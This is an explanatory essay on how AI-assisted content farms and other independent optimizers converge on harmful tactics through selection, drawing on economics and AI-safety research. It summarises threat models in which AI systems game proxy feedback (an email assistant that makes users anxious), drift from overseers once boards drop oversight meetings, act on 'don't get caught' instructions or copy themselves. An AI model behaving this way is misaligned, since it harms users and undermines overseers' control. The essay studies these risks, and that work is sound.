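# Harmful strategies that emerge when many independent actors optimize with AI

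## What it means for a market to discover a harmful strategy

Harmful strategies can emerge among people and companies who never coordinate. Each uses AI tools to get more clicks, a higher search ranking or more sales, and keeps whatever works. Over time many of them settle on the same practices, including some that leave the public worse off. Nobody chose that outcome, and the AI models may have done exactly what their users asked. The best-known examples come from web publishing.

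Recipe sites are one example. *Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes operators who use AI to create fake chefs and home cooks, including a knock-off of the actress Emily Blunt. Visitors want a recipe that works, but if the page is funded by advertising, its owner earns money when the page loads, whether or not anyone cooks the dish. A friendly face may increase that income by attracting more visitors.

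The owner of such a page is an *independent optimizer*, a person, firm or AI agent that improves its own results without coordinating with others. Clicks are a *proxy metric*, a measurable stand-in for what people value, which here is a useful recipe. The invented cook is a *gaming trick*, a change that raises the proxy metric but leaves the audience worse off, in this case because readers trust kitchen experience that does not exist. Part of the damage is an *externality*, a harm to people outside the transaction that causes it. The transaction here is the ad sale between the site and the advertiser, and the people harmed are the reader whose dinner is ruined and the honest food writer ranked one place lower in the search results. A *content farm* is an operation that publishes in bulk to earn income from advertising or referrals (commissions paid when readers go on to buy something). *AI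 slop* is the usual name for low-quality material mass-produced with generative AI.

Most of the advertising money comes through *programmatic advertising*, automated auctions that place ads on pages the advertiser usually hasn't chosen individually. When a visitor opens a page, its code sends out an ad request, which offers the ad space along with some information about the page and the visitor. Advertisers' software bids, the winning ad appears while the page is still loading, and the site's owner receives the price minus the intermediaries' fees, whether or not anyone reads the article. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that monthly ad requests from AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. (GEO is generative engine optimization, which means changing pages so that AI answer services cite or recommend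 them.) Some requests find no buyer, so the figure is a better guide to activity than to income.

In an AI content farm, the text comes from a *language model*, a program that has learned from a huge body of writing to predict what comes next in a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting and adding the next word or piece of a word. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that an operator places ahead of every job. It might tell the model to write as a grandmother from Ohio, keep the paragraphs short and put a popular search phrase in the heading. An operator can change the prompt in a minute without altering the model. In *fine-tuning*, the operator continues the model's training on chosen examples, perhaps the farm's hundred most-clicked articles. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the model keeps writing in the new way without being instructed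 to. An operator can use traffic figures to adjust the prompt or the training without knowing what other operators are doing.

### Recognising a market's discovery

A market has no mind. "Discover" is shorthand here for *selection*, the process by which tactics that pay survive and attract imitators while others disappear. Three signs suggest that selection is at work:

1. Nobody planned the result for the market as a whole, however carefully individual operators planned their own pages.
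2. The tactic persists because it pays. When the payment stops, it fades, even if no operator has had a change of heart.
3. The tactic spreads by copying, or separate operators hit on it repeatedly.

Facebook's AI spam of 2024 fits the description well. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-made posts, and that the creators were learning how to make them from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on the messaging service Telegram. Although the payment scheme is a kind of plan, it pays for popular posts and leaves creators to find out what is popular. The trade in guides then spreads what they learn to other creators. The people who sell the guides also have their own reason to spread a tactic, because they earn money from teaching it.

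A market discovering a harmful strategy differs from the case more familiar in AI research, in which one model exploits its own reward. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, describes a fictional email assistant that drafts replies and learns from positive feedback each time a user sends one. Users send more of its drafts when the assistant has made them nervous about the other person, so it learns to hint at jealousy and offence. After some years, much of the population has grown anxious and touchy. The assistant is gaming a proxy metric, and nobody planned the harm. But one company owns the assistant and chose the feedback signal, and its staff later wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email. If one recipe site made an equivalent correction, nothing would change at its competitors.

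A coordinated campaign also differs because somebody plans the whole thing. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that collapsed in 2018 in a scandal over harvested Facebook data, worked for clients who knew what they wanted. Its old web address, CambridgeAnalytica.org, is now an AI-powered content farm, according to *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The firm used the web to influence voters, but a content farm is by definition run for advertising or referral money, and it can do harm even if its operators have no political aim.

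A large operation does not by itself show that a market has discovered a harmful strategy. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media, whose owners bought legitimate news sites and filled them using AI, fake writers and plagiarism. The brothers say the sites draw 50 million page views a month, but the company is still one firm carrying out its owners' plan. A single owner can also stop such an operation. Less than two weeks after the investigation appeared, the company halted publication, at least for a time (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*).

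Better evidence of a market process would be other operators doing the same thing with other old names, or taking the brothers' place. The Cambridge Analytica site is some evidence that others are reusing old names, since it also publishes AI text under a familiar one. But these are only two cases, and their operators could have learned from the same source or even know each other.

### Content farms before generative AI

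This process predates language models. Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006, ran the how-to site eHow and others like it. Its software combined data on what people searched for with data on what advertisers would pay to appear beside those searches, and generated article titles that looked profitable. Freelancers quickly wrote articles to fit the titles, for around $15 each. The company went public in January 2011, valued at well over a billion dollars.

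A month later Google changed its ranking system to push low-quality sites down the results, an update that became known as Panda. Google said the change noticeably affected almost 12 percent of searches in the United States. The first round did little harm to eHow, but the site lost much of its search visibility when Google extended the update in April. Demand Media later deleted many eHow articles.

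By the test that applies to the Brown brothers, Demand Media alone would not show that a market had discovered the strategy, because it had executives who could plan one. But Associated Content, Suite101 and HubPages were also publishing cheap articles in bulk for search traffic, and Google's Panda update hit them as well. Google made the business much less attractive by cutting the traffic that paid for the articles, without forbidding anyone to write them.

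Generative AI has lowered the cost of producing an article. If, for illustration, a page earns $5 per thousand views, an article that costs $15 breaks even at 3,000 views, and one that costs five cents breaks even at ten. Topics far too obscure for Demand Media become worth a page, and tactics that work only occasionally become worth trying.

### The idea in AI safety research

Critch and Russell, who worry about much larger harms from AI, describe the same structure. They sort societal-scale risks by accountability, using a tree of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or a military, is primarily accountable for the technology. If so, further questions cover whether its members expected a major impact, expected harm, intended harm, and were acting for a state. If not, the risk is "Type 1", which they call diffusion of responsibility and compare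 to a tragedy of the commons, where many people each take a little too much from a shared resource.

Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from different companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. Content farms are also the work of many companies, with no one planning the overall result. They develop more slowly than the crash did, which makes them harder to deal with in one respect, because no sudden event prompts anyone to step in. The paper's comparison with lead in food is closer. Small amounts of lead can do serious harm over time, though no one can perceive it in any particular meal, and societies handle the problem through regulation and testing. Critch and Russell conclude that auditing companies one at a time will not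 be enough, and that some institution will have to watch how the systems of many companies interact.

Content farms could fit two types in the tree. Taken together, they look like Type 1, but a single farm owner who knows the articles are worthless and publishes them anyway looks more like Type 4, "willful indifference", in which people who build AI for profit or influence allow harms such as misinformation as a side effect. People in the market can still be to blame even if responsibility across it is diffuse, though how much blame they bear, and under what law, is a separate question.

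Two years before the taxonomy, Critch (2021) proposed a name for such processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people may lead or follow along the way. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

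The post applies the idea to a fictional economy, the Production Web. Companies adopt AI software that makes business decisions, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, too fast for people to follow, and eventually use up resources that humans need to live. Critch tells several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, and in a third the banks automate themselves. They all end the same way because competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop that eliminates slower ways of working, no matter who uses them. Critch therefore wants remedies that give individual agents better preferences as well as remedies that reduce the pressure or make the agents' dealings more cooperative. For content farms, the equivalents might be a model that declines to invent a chef and an advertising system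 that no longer pays for the chef's page.

One reader who admired the post objected that it assumes companies will always make the most efficient change available, when big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. This objection is fair for a whole economy but weaker for content farms, where starting a site costs little and an owner has little reason to maintain a page that earns nothing.

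Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting an AI system to do what its owner or user wants), raised a more basic objection in the comments. He argued that if the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their owners and do not care, they are badly misaligned, and that the story is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned. He asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine involved has that goal.

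Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets regularly with its board to check what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board, worried about its rivals, tells the system to carry on without the meetings. The system may even warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes. Every board would like all the others to stop giving up this oversight, but they fail to reach an agreement.

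Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment, because the system keeps its owner content for now while drifting further from what the owner really wants. He also doubted that competition was so unforgiving. He estimated that someone who saves 95 percent in a world where the average is 99 percent would lose only about half of their share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Critch replied that advantages too small to trigger regulation still add up. The exchange more or less ended there, with Critch agreeing that better alignment would help but maintaining that cooperation needed more attention.

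Much of this dispute does not apply to content farms. Christiano's question is awkward for Critch because the owners in the Production Web suffer along with everyone else. When a content farm owner asks a model for forty recipes, the model provides them, the owner earns advertising money, and other people bear the loss. This everyday sort of harm requires no misalignment between a system and its owner. For the same reason, content farms are weak evidence on the larger question of whether an economy of well-aligned machines could ruin the people who own them.

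## How trial, payoff and copying find tactics nobody designed

The owner of a content farm can keep using a tactic without knowing why it works. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, described how firms in general can succeed this way. He argued that in an uncertain world, nobody can know in advance which choice will maximize profits. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether they reasoned well or were just lucky. He concluded that economists could do without the assumption, made in mid-century textbooks, that firms choose whatever will maximize their profits.

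Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the gasoline moves to a different road, the travelers stranded there set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. Advertising money keeps web pages going in the same way.

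Alchian used the extreme case, in which business people act at random, to show how much an economist can explain without assuming any foresight. He did not believe that they really act this way, and he then added planning, imitation and trial and error back in. He ended by comparing imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

Twenty years later the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for selection in general form. Individuals must differ (variation), some kinds must survive and multiply more than others (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents (heredity). Because the conditions don't require genes, Hendrycks (2023) applies them to web browsers and AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Web pages also meet the conditions, since they differ, some earn more than others, and owners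 model new pages on the ones that made money.

A formula known as the Price equation tracks how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is any change in the trait during copying. Suppose that 50 of 100 recipe pages feature an invented cook, and that each of those leads to three pages the next month, while each honest page leads to one. The share of pages with an invented cook rises from 50 to 75 percent, entirely through the first term. If one in five copies of the invented-cook pages leaves the cook out, the second term subtracts 15 points, leaving the share at 60 percent.

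### Variation: how many things people try

Alchian points out that if enough people bet at random at a racetrack, somebody will win on all eight races. The same arithmetic applies to finding a trick that pays. If each of n independent trials finds one with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses a p of one in 10,000 and the previous section's illustrative prices of $15 for a freelancer's article and five cents for a model's.

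| Trials | Chance that at least one finds the trick | Cost at $15 each | Cost at 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | $1,500 | $5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | $150,000 | $500 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | $750,000 | $2,500 |

The trials can be spread across many operators. If 500 operators each try 100 things, and each operator has a 1 percent chance of finding the trick, somebody will almost certainly find it. Cheap AI increases the number of trials by lowering the price of each one. The $1,500 that once paid for 100 articles would now pay for 30,000, which raises one operator's chance of success from 1 percent to 95 percent.

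The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and shared models weaken that assumption. Two operators who ask the same model for recipe ideas in similar words will get similar ideas, so the second attempt adds less than a full trial. In an extreme case, suppose 50,000 pages contain only 500 different ideas, each repeated 100 times. The chance that any of them works falls from 99.3 percent to about 5 percent, but if one does work, 100 pages have it at once. The average number of successful pages is five with or without the repetition.

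Operators can recover some variety by rewriting their system prompts, switching models or feeding in their own traffic figures. It is hard to know how much real variety the market contains, because operators have little reason to publish their failures. The value of p also changes. It rises when experienced operators search where success is more likely, and falls when a platform closes a loophole.

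### Payoff: what people keep

During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, an account called FutureRiderUS posted AI-made videos of the disaster. 404 Media's *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich by Exploiting Disasters* reports that its seven most popular posts from roughly 24 hours had about 94 million views, 69 million of them from just two posts. Other influencers put the going rate at $100 to $120 per million views, which would make the seven posts worth around $10,000. The account's early videos showed firefighters holding baby animals. When views of those slowed, it switched to animals running from the flames.

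That requires only a number for each post and a willingness to drop whatever has stopped working, not a theory of why people like firefighters. Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to its best option, partly because a firm often cannot tell whether a trial succeeded, and partly because conditions change before it can compare one trial with the next. The learner is like a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to come down to reach the top of the mound.

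Social platforms remove much of the first difficulty by giving creators a view count within hours. The second difficulty remains, as the fading appeal of the baby animals suggests. The view count is also only a proxy metric, because it rises by the same amount whether a viewer believes the video or watches it in disgust.

A tactic can survive this process without being good if it does better than the tactics it competes with. For example, a clumsy fake can do well in a feed where the other fakes are clumsier. Alchian stresses that profit goes to whoever does better than their actual competitors, just as a race has a winner even if all the runners loaf.

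### Copying: how tactics travel

Alchian argues that uncertainty gives people a reason to imitate, because those who cannot work out the best course can at least see who is doing well. Imitators also innovate by accident when they copy imperfectly and the mistake occasionally turns out to be an improvement.

The simplest way to copy is to look at what is popular and ask a model for something similar, and the results are easy to find. In *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, Stan (2026) describes AI-generated channels that draw huge audiences with made-up stories about the collapse of Democratic-leaning American states. In *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, Wilkins (2026) reports that content mills produced thousands of patriotic AI videos during the American war against Iran. Similar output doesn't prove that one operator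 copied another, since several could have had the same idea separately or bought it from the same teacher.

Tang and Wikström (2024), in *‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’*, found a growing industry of middlemen who show other people how to make money from AI content. One of the teachers in Koebler's investigation of Facebook spam, Gyan Abhishek, had 115,000 YouTube subscribers and flicks through viral AI images on a giant touch screen. Such teachers sell prompts and courses, and they discuss loopholes and changes to the platforms' algorithms on one another's podcasts, so news of what works reaches many audiences quickly.

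People often pass on tactics in a more exact form than advice. Someone who buys a prompt can paste it in unchanged, while a student of an ordinary business course has to interpret what the teacher says. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* mentions shared Google Drive folders full of ready-made short videos, and creators in countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia who post dozens of images a day. With some ready-made tools, a customer could use a tactic without ever learning what it was. Gizmodo's *Google's Veo 3 Is Spawning an Icky Wave of AI Slop Coaches* describes one called Blueprint, whose promoter promised in July 2025 that it would combine "viral formulas" with swarms of AI creators and bring in millions of views while the customer slept.

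TMTPost's *教别人用AI，我赚翻了* ("I made a fortune teaching people to use AI"), published in September 2026, reports that tutorials priced at 9.9 yuan, less than two dollars, can sell more than 10,000 copies in six months on a Chinese resale site. At the top of the market, a single corporate training session can cost 300,000 yuan. These figures cover AI courses of every kind, so they are weak evidence of the size of the trade in spam techniques, but they give an idea of how cheaply a beginner can start.

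Teachers can also spread tactics that earn their students nothing. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers and the AI Tools* describes influencers who claimed to make $10,000 a month by posting stolen celebrity clips beside footage of the video game Minecraft. Such a tactic may spread because the claimed income helps sell courses.

Even an honest teacher may have succeeded by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years of tossing once a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and one player in each would have led the whole time by chance alone.

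### An experiment with the planning taken out

Real markets mix selection with human planning, so it is hard to see how much selection can do alone. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two.

Each run had 20 AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, which began as variations on a short instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent faced the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

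When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program replaced it. The program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" to create the new agent. The instruction to Claude left out the market's rules, and the agents did not know the rules or that they could go bankrupt. They got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could plan or scheme.

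The researchers set up two markets. In one, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for each output token (a word or piece of a word that the model writes). The average agent initially lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. Each condition had ten runs.

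| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Share of final agents from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

In the second row, accuracy collapsed even though the market charged for length and not for errors. This happened because length and accuracy are *correlated traits*, meaning that a change in one tends to bring a change in the other. Claude is much more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it comes from the model and not from either market.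 In the token market, the agents that wrote out their steps went bankrupt, leaving agents that were less accurate.

The inherited instructions are in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Where agents were fined for errors, they had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

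The neutral condition tests whether the agents would change even without selection. They might if Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would be the second term of the Price equation. Accuracy in the neutral condition did rise, from 38 to 67 percent, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running twelve tests. They do not rule out a bias in the rewriting.

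If the drift was real, it explains some of the improvement in the market with fines, but accuracy there still finished significantly higher than in the neutral runs. Token use in that market rose but did not finish significantly higher than in the neutral runs, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the rise to selection. The collapse in the token market is a firmer result because it went against the drift.

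It is still a small and artificial market. The researchers used one model and one kind of task, and they used a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, the number of agents and the number of rounds. The agents never traded with one another or competed for a customer. Above all, the token market paid 100 units for any answer, while a real customer who checked the sums would soon stop paying. The result therefore applies best where the people paying cannot or do not check quality, as with much of the advertising on content farms.

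### Does selection favor harmful AI?

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, uses selection theory to argue that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish. He reasons that competition between companies and between militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to favor selfishness. He calls an AI selfish if its behavior helps its own traits spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions.

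Competition can favor AI agents with weaker constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the first agent's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will generally perform better and other companies will copy it. An AI can also win customers by appearing useful when it isn't. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes competitive pressure as producing a "survival of the most addictive".

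In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that the conditions are too weak to support the prediction. Dog breeding also meets them, and breeders have deliberately made many breeds meek and obedient. Selfishness is typical of *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent decides who reproduces. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to evolutionary theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but think the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will emerge.

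Boudry and Friederich think AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to release, copy or abandon. Competition need not change that. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people also breed fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves and competing outside human control would be a grave danger.

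The agents in the arithmetic experiment were domesticated by the test of who controls reproduction, because the researchers fixed the rule for copying them. They still became useless at their job in a market that rewarded only brevity. So controlling reproduction is not enough to prevent a harmful trait if the selection rule leaves out what matters. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the result looks like selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. But the same model and method of copying produced careful agents when errors were heavily penalized, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. The experiment did not test for self-preservation or a desire for power in either market, so it does not settle the dispute about advanced AI.

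A later exchange is more relevant to content farms. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They object to the comparison with domestication because, even if AI companies select for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement or virality. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, grants this but answers that people still do the selecting, and that the harm comes from the pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes, rather than from blind evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond that breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behavior, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures, and that AI systems have already shown they can copy themselves.

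Boudry is right that people do the selecting in content farms, and what evolves is usually a prompt or a video formula rather than an AI with its own drives. But an owner who intends to make money may not have intended the particular deception that makes it. Boudry's own account of breeding allows for this, since medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless decisions, many of them unconscious, by thousands of people.

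Boudry also argues that having many breeders with different preferences makes AI less likely to converge on one harmful type. The argument is less convincing for content farms. Their owners may have very different tastes, but advertisers and platforms pay most of them for the same thing, attention.

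## Why competition can reward tricks over quality

Content farms compete hard with one another and with honest publishers. Economists usually expect such competition to protect customers, because a seller who treats them badly will lose them to one who treats them better. The Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools* that competition can also make sellers behave worse. They use "phishing" to mean any way a business gets people to do something that benefits the business and harms those people.

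In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the argument to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman some 25 years earlier. Kahneman had said that psychology treats people as machines prone to error, while the basic idea of economics is equilibrium, in which nobody passes up a chance to profit. If both are right, somebody will profit from people's errors. Investors look for unusual returns, and some will find a weakness that nobody is exploiting yet. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a *phishing equilibrium*, a market in which sellers have taken every chance for more than ordinary profit, including those that customers' mistakes create.

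Shiller told ProMarket, an online publication about competition and regulation, that competition makes phishing stronger. A business with thin margins cannot risk giving up a trick its rivals use, because it might not survive. Its owners may dislike the trick and use it anyway, out of fear or a sense of duty to their investors and employees.

Akerlof's example is the agencies that rated the safety of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crash. When banks had long relationships with their clients, the firms that sought ratings wanted accurate ones and stayed with an agency that gave them a low grade. As finance became more competitive, agencies that gave low grades lost business, and grades rose. Investors still relied on the grades and needed them to be accurate, but the agencies were competing for the business of firms that wanted high ones. Content farms are similar in that advertisers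 fund the articles, while readers depend on them.

Customers' weaknesses alone can't explain why some sellers use tricks, because every market has customers with weaknesses and plenty of sellers are honest. A useful theory also has to explain why honest rivals sometimes fail to drive the tricks out.

### Why rivals may not expose a trick

An honest firm can try telling customers what its competitors are doing. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) uses a hotel example to show how this can fail. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests do not think about parking or phone calls when they book, and then spend $20 on such extras, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, so Hilton breaks even.

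A rival called Transparent offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns the public about Hilton's charges. A guest who hears the warning learns to bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to paying $10. Including that inconvenience, Hilton costs her $90, compared with $100 at Transparent, so she stays at Hilton. The campaign loses Hilton some income but wins Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it arises even when advertising is free.

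In the hotel market, competition at least returns the hidden profit to guests through cheaper rooms. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets where this can't happen because the upfront price has a floor. Suppose a product costs $10 to supply and is worth $12 to a buyer. No firm can charge less than $5 upfront, but each can collect a hidden fee of up to $15. If two firms share the market equally and both hide the fee, each makes $10 on each of its own customers, or $5 per customer in the whole market. A firm that revealed the fees could win every customer, but only at a price of at most $12, for a profit of at most $2 per customer, so neither firm reveals them. If six firms share the market, each earns only $1.67 per customer in the whole market by hiding the fee, and revealing the fees becomes worthwhile.

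So competition among many sellers can lead them to be honest, but only if the product is worth more to buyers than it costs to make. If a product that costs $10 to make is worth only $9 to the buyer, an honest seller cannot cover its costs, so no firm has a reason to reveal anything, however many competitors it has. Deception is therefore most likely to last when the product is worst, and people who buy that product end up worse off than if they had bought nothing.

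Heidhues and his co-authors had credit cards and investment funds in mind, but a free web page has a price floor too. The price can't usefully go below zero, because a site that paid people to visit would attract visitors who came only for the money. The harm hidden from the reader is wasted time or a ruined dinner. A content farm would gain nothing by admitting that its articles are worthless.

*Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) examines why a firm would invent a trick that its rivals can copy at once. A firm at the price floor that finds a way to collect another $10 in hidden fees keeps the extra margin even after every rival copies it, whereas it earns nothing from a quality improvement that every rival copies. The firm may even be glad to share the trick, since rivals who profit from it have less reason to expose it. This reasoning fits tricks that raise the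 income from each visitor, such as spreading one article over twenty pages of advertisements. It fits clickbait less well, because a headline that wins clicks mostly takes them from other pages, and the advantage shrinks as others copy it.

### A model of clickbait and quality

All these models depend on customers who overlook something, but *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) finds a bad outcome even when users judge every item perfectly.

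In their model, two or more creators each make one item and choose how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into it. Both raise engagement, a proxy metric such as clicks, reposts or watch time, but tricks do so at a lower production cost. When a user arrives, the platform excludes any item that would give that user negative utility (utility measures how well off something leaves a person). It then recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement, breaking ties at random. The user consumes the item if its utility is at least zero, which is what they could get elsewhere. The recommended item's creator receives a prize of 1. Every creator pays the cost of production, whether or not anyone sees their item.

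The researchers' first example is Twitter, which counted reposts with an added comment the same as ordinary reposts. A creator could earn the first kind cheaply by being offensive, or the second kind by doing better work. Write q for quality, x for tricks and g for the cost of one unit of tricks, which lies between 0 and 1. For two creators and users with a tolerance for tricks of 1, the example becomes:

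utility = q − x + 1

engagement = q + x

cost = q + g·x

The 1 in the first line is the baseline utility, the value to a user of a post that took no effort at all.

A creator who spends a given amount, s, starts with tricks, because a unit of money adds 1/g to engagement when spent on tricks and only 1 when spent on quality. The creator adds tricks until x reaches 1, at a cost of g, when any more would make the user leave. After that, each further unit of tricks requires a unit of quality to keep the user, and the two together cost 1 + g. A creator who spends more than g therefore produces (s − g)/(1 + g) units of quality and one more unit of tricks than of quality, which leaves the user with zero. A creator who spends less than g produces no quality and leaves the user with 1 − s/g.

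The remaining choice is how much to spend. More spending always buys more engagement, so the bigger spender wins and the loser gets nothing back. Economists call this an all-pay contest. In equilibrium both creators must be unpredictable, because a rival who knew that a creator would spend 0.60 could spend 0.61 and win. Suppose one creator's spending is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the other spends s in that range, it wins with probability s, for an expected profit of s − s = 0. Spending more than 1 loses money. Neither creator can therefore gain by deviating when both choose their spending this way, so this is an equilibrium. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when tricks cost something and users are alike, it is the only equilibrium in which all creators follow the same strategy.

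Users see only the winner's item, and the winner's cost is the larger of two random draws, which has density 2s. Averaging over it gives

mean quality consumed = (1 − g)²(2 + g) / (3(1 + g))

mean user utility = g²/3

The table compares these values with two other ways of recommending.

| Platform recommends by | Mean quality | Mean tricks | Mean user utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tricks free (g = 0) | 0.667 | 1.667 | 0 |
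| Engagement, g = 0.1 | 0.515 | 1.512 | 0.003 |
| Engagement, g = 0.5 | 0.139 | 1.056 | 0.083 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality alone | 0.667 | 0 | 1.667 |

Under random choice, effort does not improve a creator's chances, so nobody makes any, and users get the baseline. Creators prefer random choice too, because each earns half a prize on average without any effort, whereas in the engagement contest their combined effort cancels out the whole prize on average. The last row is an ideal, because a platform usually cannot observe quality directly.

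### Why dearer tricks can lower quality and still help users

In this model, making tricks take more effort reduces quality because a creator invests in quality to make room for more tricks. When g is 0.5, a creator who puts in the maximum effort of 1 uses half of it on the first unit of tricks. Each further unit of tricks comes with a unit of quality, and the two together take 1.5 units of effort, so the remaining half raises quality to only 0.333. When tricks take no effort, the same creator reaches a quality of 1.

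Users gain for a different reason. They get positive utility only when the winner has spent less than g, which is too little to use up their patience. This happens in 1% of recommendations when g is 0.1 and in 25% when g is 0.5. The winning posts in these cases are less irritating than the others but contain no quality.

Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them and put more into quality. In the example, however, making tricks easier raises the quality people consume but leaves them slightly worse off.

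The paper does not model AI, but the example can show what a general fall in production costs would do. If g is 0.5 and the costs of quality and tricks both halve, mean quality rises from 0.139 to about 0.56, but mean user utility falls from 0.083 to about 0.02 because the extra tricks outweigh the gain in quality.

More competitors would not solve the problem. As the number of creators grows very large, mean quality with free tricks falls from 0.667 toward 0.5, because each creator has a smaller chance of winning and most spend almost nothing. At g = 0.5, mean user utility rises, but only toward 0.25, a quarter of what random choice provides. Extra choice can also leave users worse off for reasons unrelated to tricks. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) constructs a case in which two platforms serve two groups of users with different AI models. When a third model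 becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and average user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84. The drop is tiny, but as with the creators, it results from each business making its own best choice.

### How far the result extends

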